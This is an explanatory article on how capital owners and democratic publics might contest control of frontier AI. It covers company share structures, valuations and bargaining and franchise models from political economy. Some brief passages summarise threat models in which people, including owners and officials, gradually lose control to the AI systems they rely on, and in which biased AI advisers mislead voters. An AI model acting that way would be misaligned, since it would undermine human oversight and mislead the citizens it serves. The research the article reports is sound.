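# Conflict between capital owners and democratic publics over control of advanced AI

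## The parties, what they contest, and where matters stand

A few companies, most of them American, build and run the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Founders and investors own those companies, and a smaller group among them decides how the systems behave. As AI takes over more human work, voters or elected governments may want that power for themselves. The owners might hand it over, bargain over it or fight to keep it.

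Much writing about the dangers of AI concerns whether people can keep control of it. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, a University of Oxford discussion paper, Carvalho (2025) objects that it also matters "who controls those who control the AI". In his bad case, AI and robots end owners' dependence on workers, so the rich lose their reason to support public education or democratic institutions. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very harmful outcome. Even a milder version would matter while AI is replacing a large share of human work and human institutions still govern, because the choices people make then may be hard to undo.

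### What a dispute can be about

Someone who demands "public control of AI" may want any of four things. The first is income, meaning the profits from AI and the taxes or dividends that could spread them. The second is ownership, meaning legal title to a company's shares or assets. The third is control, meaning the power to decide what a company trains an AI system to do, who may use the system, and whether it runs. The fourth is physical possession of the model weights and computing hardware. Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's answers; anyone with a copy and enough machines can run the model without its maker's consent. Computing hardware means the specialised chips that companies use to train and run models, and the data centres that house and power those chips.

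In practice, different parties can hold ownership, control and possession. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, counts Amazon and Google among its shareholders, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explained that such business partners hold a class of stock with almost no votes. They have ownership and a claim on income without control. Anthropic also rents much of its computing capacity, and Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put one of its contracts, with the rocket company SpaceX, at $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX, which also owns Anthropic's competitor xAI, therefore possesses some of the machines that Anthropic uses. It could breach the contract and switch them off, but it could not decide what Claude learns.

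The same distinctions apply to plans for giving the public a share, since citizens could receive a yearly payment without any say over the AI systems that paid for it. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a fund with both dividends and voting rights, while President Donald Trump has spoken more loosely of making the public "a partner". PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) noted that such plans leave control of the money unsettled: Congress would have to approve the spending if the earnings went into the ordinary treasury, while a separate fund would open a new fight over who runs it.

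Most of the income has yet to arrive. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026 in internal documents, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. Anthropic recorded a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, probably because of an accounting effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which examines the company's share prospectus, found that Anthropic's rising share price forced it to revalue notes it had issued. Its cash flow for the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion. ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) instead took the loss as a sign of heavy spending.

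### The three parties

Capital owners are the founders, investors and shareholders of the firms that build and run advanced AI. The dispute centres on frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models of their time. Their owners are not united. Google, for example, holds stock in Anthropic and also competes with it. Ordinary savers are also owners, in a small way. ABC News expected index funds to bring Anthropic shares into American retirement accounts soon after the company's listing. These savers have a financial interest in high AI profits but, as voters, may also have an interest in taxing them.

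The government in office is the executive and the officials who answer to it. It regulates AI companies, buys from them and may own part of them. Lichtenberg reported an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the Trump administration had stakes of some kind in roughly 20 private companies by June 2026. None of the companies he listed was a frontier AI company.

The democratic public means citizens acting through votes, legislatures, courts and organised pressure. Legislatures and courts are included because citizens can use them to bind an executive, even if these institutions sometimes side with it.

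A government and its public can want different things. In the first half of 2026, according to Lichtenberg's article on Trump and AI, Republican strategists saw polls showing growing unease about AI among Trump's own voters. Republican lawmakers repeatedly tried to pass limits on the industry, citing job losses and child safety, and the White House rebuffed them each time. Lichtenberg names no bill and gives no poll figures, so there is little evidence of how large the gap was. Still, the episode shows why defying or pleasing a president is not necessarily the same as defying or pleasing voters.

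### How far a dispute can go

Conflict over an AI company can take six forms, in rising order of severity:

1. Persuasion: public argument, private advice to officials, published proposals.
2. Lobbying and election money: paid efforts to shape laws, and spending for or against candidates.
3. Litigation: asking a court to block a measure or enforce one.
4. Exit or investment strike: moving the business elsewhere, or holding back investment, credit or services, by plan or by separate decisions, in a way that punishes a policy.
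5. Coercion: getting one's way by threatening or imposing harm, whether economic, legal, digital or physical.
6. Armed force: organised violence, the extreme case of coercion.

Both sides can act at most of these levels, and they need not act at the same one. The US Department of War imposed a harm on Anthropic in 2026 by labelling it a supply-chain risk, and the company responded with a lawsuit. A federal judge ruled on 27 August that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to the timeline in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Disputes also do not move through the levels in order, since firms often lobby and sue in the same month.

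The fourth and fifth levels are the hardest to tell apart. A company that closes its offices in a country because of a new tax is at level four. If it threatens to cut off the software the country's hospitals run on until parliament repeals the tax, it has reached level five. Carvalho expects that dominant AI companies could launch "the equivalent of national strikes on countries" by denying them access to critical applications. Such a strike could be at either level, depending on how much harm it did and whether the company used that harm as a threat.

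Investors can influence governments without taking any action. Governments depend on private investment for jobs and tax revenue, so ministers may drop a policy merely because they expect investors to dislike it. Political scientists call this the structural power of business. A cold war, at the other end of the range, is a lasting hostile standoff in which each side can badly hurt the other, so both compete indirectly. Between a state and a company, it would mean staying at level five for years without moving to level six.

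### Where matters stand in December 2026

AI models now work as agents that plan and carry out the steps toward a user's goal with little supervision. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they are still far from replacing most professionals. The Remote Labor Index is a test made up of real, paid freelance projects. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its newest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, did at least as well as the human professional on 41.3% of them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%.

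The change has gone further inside the leading firms. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's report on the company's securities filing. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The 26% estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the company was preparing to sell shares when it published both figures. Revenue is harder to inflate, and Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Mowshowitz read the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, and noted that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

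In June 2026, PYMNTS put OpenAI's private valuation at $850 billion and Anthropic's at more than $900 billion. Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic to Debut on Wall Street with $1.5 Trillion Valuation* (2026) called the share offering the biggest of all time. By 1 December the share price had passed $110, which would put the company's value near $2 trillion.

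Betz and Revell (2026) reported in *SpaceX makes historic debut; Musk solidifies status as world’s first trillionaire* that SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026 and listed in June at roughly $1.77 trillion. El-Balad's *SPCX Stock* (2026) put the company's value at $1.9 trillion on 7 December. Part of that value comes from rockets and satellites, so it does not show what xAI alone is worth.

OpenAI remains private, and its investors have been less eager. It had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by early November it had raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Ehsan, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). By 1 December the company was still seeking money, up to a total of $20 billion, and had moved its expected listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising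 Continues* (2026).

Buyers of these shares gained little control over SpaceX. Elon Musk, its founder and chief executive, held about 82.4% of the votes after the offering, Fortune (2026) reported in June. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Class A shares sold to the public carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten and their holders elect a majority of the board. Only a Class B vote can remove Musk, and he controls that vote. In a letter that Fortune (2026) covered in May, overseers of investment funds complained that "as a mathematical matter" he could lose his posts only by voting against himself. A merger with Tesla, his car company, would reduce his voting power but could still leave him with a majority, according to *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk* (Mullick, 2026). *SpaceX and Tesla Near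 a Merger* (Pritchard, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the two companies could agree terms by the end of the year.

Anthropic's arrangement is more elaborate. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and no claim on profits. Buyers of the public Class A stock split the other 49.9%, however many shares they own. If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the arrangement. The founders' economic stake is much smaller than their vote. Lichtenberg puts each founder's holding at about 240 million shares, and judging by his other figures, the seven together own roughly a tenth of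 the company.

However, a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, elects a majority of the directors. It does so through its own share, which also carries no profits. Its trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic created the trust to balance profit against its stated purpose of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Mowshowitz found that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees, who have a limited vote, join them. He expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to run it afterwards.

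OpenAI has a third model. Under the structure it adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation appoints the board of the company.

Companies outside AI also use special share classes. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of all companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. These classes matter for any plan to give the public control by giving it shares. A public fund that bought every Class A share in Anthropic would lose any shareholder vote on which the founders agreed, and could not pick the majority of the board. In SpaceX it would face Musk's Class B stock. These structures protect founders from other shareholders but not from a statute, a court order or a seizure, so the dispute is more likely to be fought through governments than at shareholder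 meetings.

### What evidence there is

No legislature has yet taken control of a frontier AI system from its owners, so the evidence about what would happen is indirect. Theorists can work out which moves would benefit each side, but their answers depend on their assumptions. Carvalho notes that his argument about the political power of AI companies depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up with the leading models. If catching up is easy, no company can extract concessions from a country for long.

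Historical records show how owners responded when they stood to lose land, mines or factories. Those owners needed people to work and defend their property. AI may remove that need, but a state would then need fewer people too, so the comparison could mislead in either direction about how well AI's owners could resist.

Crisis exercises, in which participants play officials and executives, reveal misjudgements and surprises that a model leaves out. But the designers choose the scenario, and players don't lose real money when they make a bad move. Surveys have a similar weakness because they record what people say they want before they have to give anything up for it.

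How companies and governments have behaved up to December 2026 is the most direct evidence, because it involves the actual parties and large sums of money. But it covers only a few years, during which no owner of a frontier company has had to choose between giving up the business and fighting for it.

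## Theory: why owners would resist losing control

Economists and political scientists have given several reasons to expect conflict over more than the price when a government tries to buy control of a company. If owners cared only about money, price would be the only thing to argue about. Most of this work is about factories, taxes or wars between states, so its arguments need some adjustment before they fit AI.

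### Authority and profit

During the depression of the 1930s, big business in the United States, France and pre-Hitler Germany opposed government spending to create jobs, even though the spending would have raised profits. The Polish economist Michał Kalecki offered an explanation in *Political Aspects of Full Employment* (1943). He assumed that the government would borrow the money, so firms could not object that their taxes would rise.

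Kalecki thought business leaders feared losing their indirect hold over the government. When owners lose confidence in a government, they invest less and people lose their jobs, so ministers avoid anything that might alarm owners. A government that can create jobs through its own purchases depends less on their confidence. Business leaders also objected to public investment because it could lead to nationalised transport or utilities. And if full employment lasted, employers could no longer keep order by threatening to sack people, because a sacked worker would soon find another job. Kalecki concluded that business leaders value "discipline in the factories" and "political stability" more than profits.

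Kalecki predicted that business in a democracy would favour limited interventions, such as measures to promote private investment, according to *Rediscovering Kalecki*, an account by The Political Quarterly, the journal that published his article. The AI equivalent would be a company that welcomes subsidies for its data centres but opposes a publicly owned laboratory.

Kalecki's point about the threat of dismissal applies poorly to AI, since owners who need few workers have little use for that threat. His broader claim, that owners may give up profit to keep authority, still matters. Such an owner might accept a large yearly dividend for citizens but fight a law that let a public body decide which models the company trains. Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, observed that surprisingly many Silicon Valley leaders say they support redistribution, including a universal basic income.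 He added that while AI is privately owned, citizens can only react to AI companies' big decisions or try to limit them.

Kalecki's evidence was thin. He inferred what business leaders wanted from what they opposed, and he granted that their experts may have sincerely believed their mistaken economics. If they did, some of the opposition came from a mistake about what would be profitable. The share structures at SpaceX and Anthropic are better evidence that founders value control separately from income.

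### Influence without a plan

Later writers developed Kalecki's remark about confidence into the theory of structural power. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the American political scientist Charles Lindblom pointed out that business executives make many decisions that the public depends on, such as where to build and how many people to employ. Officials in a market economy cannot order executives to invest, so they have to offer inducements. Lindblom called the result the "privileged position" of business.

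In the same year the sociologist Fred Block argued that business could have this influence even if owners had no common political aim. His essay, which Jacobin republished in 2020 as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, traces it to owners' separate decisions about how much to invest. Each owner considers only his own prospects, but their combined decisions give them a veto over policy.

Block described what tends to happen when a reforming left-wing government wins an election. Speculators sell the currency, prices rise, and the government responds with controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange. The controls frighten firms further, so investment falls and unemployment grows. Eventually the government gives up its reforms, loses office or falls to a coup. Block had several cases in mind, including Chile under Salvador Allende. He considered conspiracies against such governments "basically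 superfluous" because ordinary self-interest was enough to paralyse them.

Owners have sometimes planned investment strikes. Nicholas Biddle, president of the Second Bank of the United States, tightened credit in 1833 to pressure President Andrew Jackson. Investors in AI could do similar damage without meaning to pressure anyone. If each sold shares or postponed a data centre because a government takeover looked likely, the economy could slump before any company made a threat.

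Block found that the owners' veto weakens in major wars, deep depressions and postwar reconstruction. In a war, the government controls the movement of capital, and military orders replace private investment. In a depression, owners have little investment left to withhold. President Franklin Roosevelt could take the United States off the gold standard in 1933 because investors had no safer country to move their money to. By this reasoning, AI companies are best protected during a boom that depends on their spending and most exposed after a crash. Block added that recovery restores the veto, so a reforming government may have only a short time to act.

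Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, tested the theory with a formal model. They concluded that almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued private investment, provided the right taxes and transfers are already in place. For example, a steady tax on the profits that owners withdraw to spend takes the same fraction now or later, so it gives them no reason to invest less. But if owners learn today that the tax will start next year, they can avoid it by withdrawing money this year. Przeworski and Wallerstein found that investment does fall while owners wait for redistribution to take effect. A long debate in Congress about a public stake in AI companies could also reduce investment, even if the final law would not.

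Skocpol (1980), a sociologist who examined the New Deal, objected that neo-Marxist theories gave too little weight to the independent influence of governments and political parties. Two countries under the same pressure from investors may respond differently if one has a stronger civil service or a better organised governing party. A government with its own AI engineers and computing hardware would presumably be better able to resist that pressure.

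AI companies may also have a kind of power that Block did not consider. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025), a legal article, describes governments that buy core security and surveillance functions from technology firms. As officials build AI into more of their work, they will find it harder to withdraw. War reduces a government's dependence on private investment but could increase its dependence on these suppliers, though a government at war can often compel a supplier to keep working.

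### How the very rich defend wealth

The political scientist Winters (2011) put the defence of wealth at the centre of his theory of oligarchy. His article *Oligarchy and Democracy* (The American Interest, 2011) describes how, for most of history, rich people protected their property with castles and private armies. Modern states then offered to protect property by law, and the rich disarmed on that condition. Winters noted that wealthy people still hire private militias where a state fails to protect them.

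In a democracy the main threat to large fortunes is taxation, and the rich resist it with lawyers, accountants and lobbyists. Winters gives the example of the early American income tax, which at first fell only on the richest 1% of earners. The top rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918, and many of the richest Americans then stopped filing tax returns. In 1921, filings by the rich were at 19% of their 1916 level on average, and filings by people earning more than $1 million were at 10%. Merely affluent taxpayers lacked the means to defy the law this way, and they filed more returns than before. Congress cut taxes on the rich in 1921, 1924 and 1926, bringing the top rate down to 25%, and the rich began filing again.

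Winters calls this a tax strike. A recession in 1920 and 1921 also cut high incomes, so defiance probably does not explain the whole fall in filings. The success did not last. The Depression and the Second World War raised the top rate to 94% by 1944, which fits Block's view that owners lose influence in a crisis.

Winters thinks the rich have something close to a veto over policies that threaten their wealth. On other questions, such as abortion or immigration, they disagree as much as everyone else. A public body that controlled AI companies and put safety or employment before profit would reduce the value of the companies' shares, so owners might treat it as a threat to their wealth even if they kept their shares. They might not unite against a rule that left profits alone.

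In *Billionaires*, a review of Winters's book, Hägel (2012) objected that Winters may underestimate the influence of the very rich by focusing exclusively on how they defend their wealth. Some of them also want to change society. An AI founder might resist public control because of strong opinions about how the technology should develop, a motive that Winters's theory leaves out.

### Why a deal should beat a fight

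Strong motives to resist do not explain why two sides would end up in a fight that leaves both worse off. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states go to war when both would do better to agree on the likely result beforehand. In his example, two people can agree on how to split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

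The same reasoning applies to a dispute over an AI company. A fight here means any costly attempt to win outright, from an investment strike to a seizure. Suppose the prize is worth V and the owners would win a fight for it with probability p. Fighting costs the owners c and the public d, so on average the owners get pV − c from a fight and the public gets (1 − p)V − d. Both sides prefer a deal to a fight if the deal gives the owners a share worth between pV − c and pV + d.

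Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is worth 100, the owners have a 0.3 chance of winning it, and in a fight the owners would lose 10 and the public 15, whoever wins. The owners would expect 30 − 10 = 20 from a fight, and the public 70 − 15 = 55. Any deal that gives the owners between 20 and 45 is better for both than fighting. The width of this range equals the combined losses from fighting, 25, so a more destructive fight leaves more room for agreement.

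Fearon also explained how the two sides could fail to reach a deal within this range. Each may know things about its own strength that the other does not, and each has a reason to exaggerate. If the owners believed their chance of winning was 0.6, they would demand at least 50, while a public that still believed it was 0.3 would concede at most 45. Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan was stronger than most Russian leaders thought. Telling them so would not have worked, because they had no reason to believe it, and revealing its war plans would have made the plans less likely to succeed. A company that planned to resist a takeover with an unreleased AI system would have the same difficulty.

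### When the owners are getting stronger

Even with perfect information, a deal can fail if one side expects to gain strength. Suppose better AI raises the owners' chance of winning to 0.8, perhaps because the government has come to depend on their systems.

| | Owners' chance of winning | Owners expect from a fight | Public expects from a fight | Owners' share in a deal both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
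| Now | 0.3 | 20 | 55 | 20 to 45 |
| Later | 0.8 | 70 | 5 | 70 to 95 |

The owners will later refuse anything below 70, which leaves the public at most 30. The public can expect 55 if it fights now, so it has reason to do so even though fighting would reduce the two sides' combined total by 25.

A lasting deal that gave the owners 35 and the public 65 would be better for both than fighting. But even if the owners offer it sincerely, they can reopen the deal once their chance of winning reaches 0.8 and get at least 70, and the public can foresee this. This is a commitment problem, because both sides know the deal would be better but neither can make the other's promise reliable. Both may regret the fight afterwards even though neither made a mistake.

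Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is worth more than the two sides save by staying at peace. In the example, the shift is worth 50 and peace saves 25. If the owners' future chance of winning were only 0.55, the shift would be worth exactly 25, and the public would gain nothing by fighting early.

The side that is losing strength has the motive to attack first. Fearon wrote that a declining state fears a future attack less than "the peace it will have to accept" later. In a dispute over AI, the public is the declining side, so under the model a government has a reason to seize control early. The owners gain from delay, because they can get at most 45 today but at least 70 if they can postpone the dispute until their chance of winning is 0.8. This would make stalling, by lobbying or in court, more attractive to them than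 open defiance.

Owners have a similar problem when a concession would itself weaken them. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns did not trust him to stop there, and their refusal led to a war. The owners of an AI company would have the same worry if a government asked for a copy of its model weights. Suppose giving up the weights left the owners with no chance in a later fight. The public could then expect 85 from fighting, so it would leave the owners at most 15. The owners can expect 20 from fighting today, so they would refuse to hand over the weights.

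Powell describes a result of Fearon's in which two sides never fight as long as each concession only slightly changes their odds of winning a fight. A gradual transfer of authority might therefore succeed where a demand for everything at once would fail.

### What the model assumes

The worked example has a single prize, but the parties may want different things. If the public mainly wants income and the owners mainly want control, the owners can keep control and pay the public in return. Such a deal has its own commitment problem, because citizens without control would depend on the owners to keep paying.

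The model also assumes that nobody can enforce a deal. Fearon was writing about states, which have no court above them, but a court can hold an AI company to a contract. Owners' promises would become worthless only if the owners grew strong enough to defy or rewrite the law, and it is far from certain that AI will make them that strong. A government's promises are less secure. Powell mentions that one Congress cannot bind another, so owners who accept a 20% public stake cannot be sure that a later Congress won't take more. He finds the same difficulty in Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model of coups and democratic transitions within states.

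Fearon suggests that the rising side could give up part of its new strength in advance. In the example, any arrangement that kept the owners' future chance at or below 0.55 would remove the public's reason to fight early. For instance, an independent custodian might hold the computing hardware, or the government might keep a capable AI system of its own. Speed also matters, because Powell's condition concerns how far power shifts between one round of bargaining and the next. A slow shift may be peaceful but could still leave the public with much less than it has now.

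In the model, each side acts as a single decision-maker. Powell shows that when a side is divided, the faction in power may start a fight that is bad for its country if the fight improves its chance of staying in power. A founder who would lose his job under public control has a similar reason to reject a deal that most shareholders would accept. A president who expects to win votes by attacking an AI company also has a reason to reject a settlement, even if it would make voters better off.

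Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war happened is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The model can show what makes a conflict over AI more likely, but not how likely it is.

### Whether owners could resist together

The owners of AI companies compete with each other, which makes it hard for them to resist together. If the government took over one company, its competitors could hire its staff and win its customers. Each owner would also prefer to let the others fight the government. AI companies have already financed rival political groups in American elections.

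These divisions matter most for resistance that owners must coordinate. A threat to cut off a country's AI services would fail if one capable company kept serving it. The divisions matter much less for the kinds of influence that Block and Winters described, since investors can sell their shares at the same time without agreeing to, and each billionaire can hire his own tax lawyers. Division can even hinder a settlement, because no single owner can make an agreement on behalf of the others.

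Many owners have little reason to resist public control. An investor who holds AI shares as a small part of a broad portfolio would lose money if a conflict damaged the rest of the economy. Pension savers may also gain more from public control than they lose on their shares. But these owners rarely decide what a company does. Furendal notes that managers hold most of the real control in companies with many shareholders, and that some founders, such as Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, keep a majority of the votes.

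Some founders might welcome public control because they want the public to regard their power as legitimate, or because they worry more about a competitor than about voters. A founder who expects a reckless rival to build a dangerous system first could prefer an authority that restrains them both. That preference makes sense only if the authority can restrain every serious competitor, including those abroad. A founder can also express support for such an authority without giving anything up while it doesn't exist.

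Compensation is the strongest reason to think that owners might give way. States have often bought what they might otherwise have fought over, and Fearon cites the American purchases of Louisiana and Alaska. In the worked example, both sides would be better off than if they fought if the government bought the company today for any price between 20 and 45. An immediate purchase also avoids the commitment problem, because owners who have sold the company cannot use its future strength to demand more.

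Buying out the owners would be difficult in practice. Anthropic alone would cost nearly $2 trillion, and roughly nine-tenths of that would go to shareholders who have much less say than the founders over whether the company resists. If Kalecki was right about authority, the founders might want a continuing role in running the company, or more than the market price. Waiting would make a purchase more expensive, because the owners would not sell for less than 70 once their chance of winning had risen to 0.8.

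## Theory: whether automation weakens the public's bargaining power

AI could raise the owners' chance of winning a dispute, partly because the public would have less to withhold. Employers have needed workers, and governments have needed taxpayers and soldiers, so both have had reasons to keep them on their side. Several writers expect AI to remove those reasons. Others reply that voters would still control the law, and that owners could lose their leverage too.

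### What the public can withhold

A strike works when an employer cannot easily replace the strikers. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concludes that strikes would have no "bite" once machines did all the work. Partial automation could strengthen strikes for a while. If AI did nine-tenths of the work at a port, the people doing the rest could still close it, though they might not do so on behalf of those who had lost their jobs.

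Employees also limit what their leaders can do, even when nobody strikes. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. As 80,000 Hours points out, anyone running an organisation of that size has to persuade many people that its work is acceptable. The leaders of a company staffed mainly by AI systems would not need to persuade so many.

Taxes give citizens a different kind of influence. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for more than a century, and most governments draw their revenue largely from what their citizens earn. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this dependence gave governments a reason to educate people and grant them political rights. If wages shrank and AI profits grew, a government could tax AI companies instead, and it would then have more reason to please them.

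Governments have also needed people to fight for them. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats the families they come from risks a mutiny. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would weaken that restraint and make revolt, the public's last resort, harder to organise. But a country could automate most of its office work and still have a human army, so citizens might keep this protection after strikes had stopped being effective.

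Automation does not directly take away people's votes, since a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, but voters still depend on officials to carry out their decisions. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI could change society too fast for elections every few years to have much effect, and that biased AI advisers could mislead voters. Kulveit and colleagues expect that politicians could keep winning elections while relying on AI systems to draft laws and explain what they mean.

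### Why an elite would share power

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that nineteenth-century European elites gave the vote to people who would probably tax them because the elites feared revolution and could not credibly promise future redistribution without extending the vote.

In their model, a rich elite governs a poorer majority that can organise a revolt only in some years. In those years, the elite can offer the majority either money or the vote. The majority knows that the money will stop once it can no longer revolt. The vote is more reliable because it lets the majority set taxes itself.

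Suppose the majority receives 40 a year under elite rule, or 60 in a year when the elite makes the largest concessions it can. Under democracy it would receive 60 every year. A revolt would destroy part of the economy and leave the majority with 50 a year. Both sides value income received a year later at nine-tenths of the same income now. If a revolt is possible in one year in five, occasional concessions are worth the same to the majority as a steady 45.6 a year. That is less than 50, so the elite must offer the vote to prevent a revolt. If a revolt is possible in seven years out of ten, the concessions are worth a steady 54.6, and the majority accepts them without getting the vote.

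Oddly, in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a majority that can threaten revolt more often is less likely to gain the vote. They use this result to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, created a welfare state before it became a democracy. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), which restates the model, describes how Chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance while banning the party whose supporters he was trying to win over. The model implies that a yearly payment is a poor bargain for a public that expects AI to weaken it, unless the payment comes with some lasting power to enforce it.

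The elite in the 2000 model cannot use repression. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, gave it that option. In their version the elite prefers sharing power to repression if

σ > (y_A − y_D) / (1 − β)

where σ is the cost of repression, y_A and y_D are the elite's yearly income under its own rule and under democracy, and β is the weight it gives to the next year. In the example β is 0.9, and democracy costs the elite the 20 a year that the majority gains. That loss is worth 20 / 0.1 = 200 in total. The table assumes that revolt is possible too rarely for occasional concessions to work.

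| | Before automation | Repression becomes cheaper | Labour becomes less valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's yearly income under elite rule | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Majority's yearly income under democracy | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Elite's total loss from democracy | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Cost of repression | 250 | 150 | 250 |
| Elite's cheaper option | Share power | Repress | Repress |

Cheaper repression makes the elite more likely to repress. Less valuable labour has two opposing effects. People with low incomes have less to lose from a revolt, which is why Acemoglu and Robinson, in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, consider revolt more likely in a recession. But democracy also costs the elite more, since the majority would now take 40 a year from it instead of 20. In the example, the elite turns to repression even though repression costs as much as before.

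The example holds the size of the economy fixed. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the elite could give the majority 60 a year and hardly notice. The majority would be well off, but its income would depend on the elite's goodwill.

Citizens of today's democracies already have the vote, and Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take it away. They acknowledge that coups happen but argue that excluding people again is difficult once political parties have formed. The model can therefore explain why elites conceded democracy, but it cannot show whether democracy would survive if automation made the public easier to ignore.

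### Evidence that fear brings reform

British history fits the model fairly well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 Reform Act, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots in London's Hyde Park preceded the 1867 Act, which expanded the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that other causes contributed, including changing values, parties looking for new supporters, and pressure from the middle class.

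Aidt and Jensen tested the idea on Europe between 1820 and 1938. Fear of revolution is hard to measure, so they counted revolutions in other countries, reasoning that news from abroad would alarm an elite and encourage its opponents. Their main analysis used 16 major upheavals, and in some versions they gave more weight to those in nearby countries or countries with related languages. They compared the counts with the share of men who could vote in 12 Western European countries, and with the dates of voting reforms in a wider group of 21.

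Aidt and Jensen found that one additional revolution abroad was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75% higher odds of a reform. A country with a 5% chance of reform in a given year would then have a chance of about 8%. They controlled for income, education, war and other likely causes, and calculated that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to account for the whole result. Still, a revolution abroad may also change an elite's opinion of what is just, and statistics can't fully separate that effect from fear of revolution.

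In *Reforming to Survive* (2022), Rasmussen and Knutsen studied social policy after the Russian Revolution of 1917. In January 1919 the Bolsheviks invited radical groups from selected countries to help found the Communist International, an organisation for spreading revolution. The researchers treated an invitation as a sign that a country's elite had reason to fear revolution. Countries with invited groups later cut working hours more than other countries did and passed more generous social programmes.

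Rasmussen and Knutsen also searched Norwegian archives for what politicians and employers said at the time. Norway's parliament had rejected an eight-hour working day in 1909 and 1915 but passed one in 1919, the year the Labour Party joined the Comintern. *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies*, a summary of their book, quotes the Conservative politician Fredrik Stang: "The choice is between electoral reform or revolution and civil war". Norway had stayed neutral in the First World War, so its elites were not rewarding the public for fighting. Rasmussen and Knutsen chose Norway partly because they could read its archives, but they also expected the effect to be strong there.

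The threat faded in 1923 and 1924. Reforms that parliament had already passed survived, but politicians dropped the ones they had only promised. If AI companies behaved the same way, a dividend already written into law would be worth far more than a pledge to share profits later. However, Rasmussen and Knutsen found that the reforms lasted partly because new Communist parties sustained the threat for decades, so a public that lost all its leverage might lose even the laws it had won.

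Both studies concern people who could stop factories and fight in the streets. The studies are good evidence that frightened elites make concessions, but they cannot show whether elites would fear people whose work nobody needs.

### When a government no longer needs its people

Kulveit and colleagues think the public could lose its influence without any plot or sudden advance in AI. Companies that replace people with AI outcompete those that don't, and governments that rely on AI gain an advantage over other governments. Each step looks sensible to whoever takes it. The companies that profit then use their money to influence politics and public opinion, which makes the next step easier.

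Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the companies and paying the public could make matters worse, because citizens would depend on the government for income while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. A government that took control of AI from its owners would have the same advantage over its citizens, so the public would not necessarily gain power. Owners and officials could also lose control to the AI systems they rely on, leaving neither the owners nor the public in charge.

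*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Mass unemployment could provoke a political reaction well before people became powerless. Kulveit and colleagues expect the companies' influence to weaken that reaction, but they don't estimate whether the reaction or the loss of power would come first.

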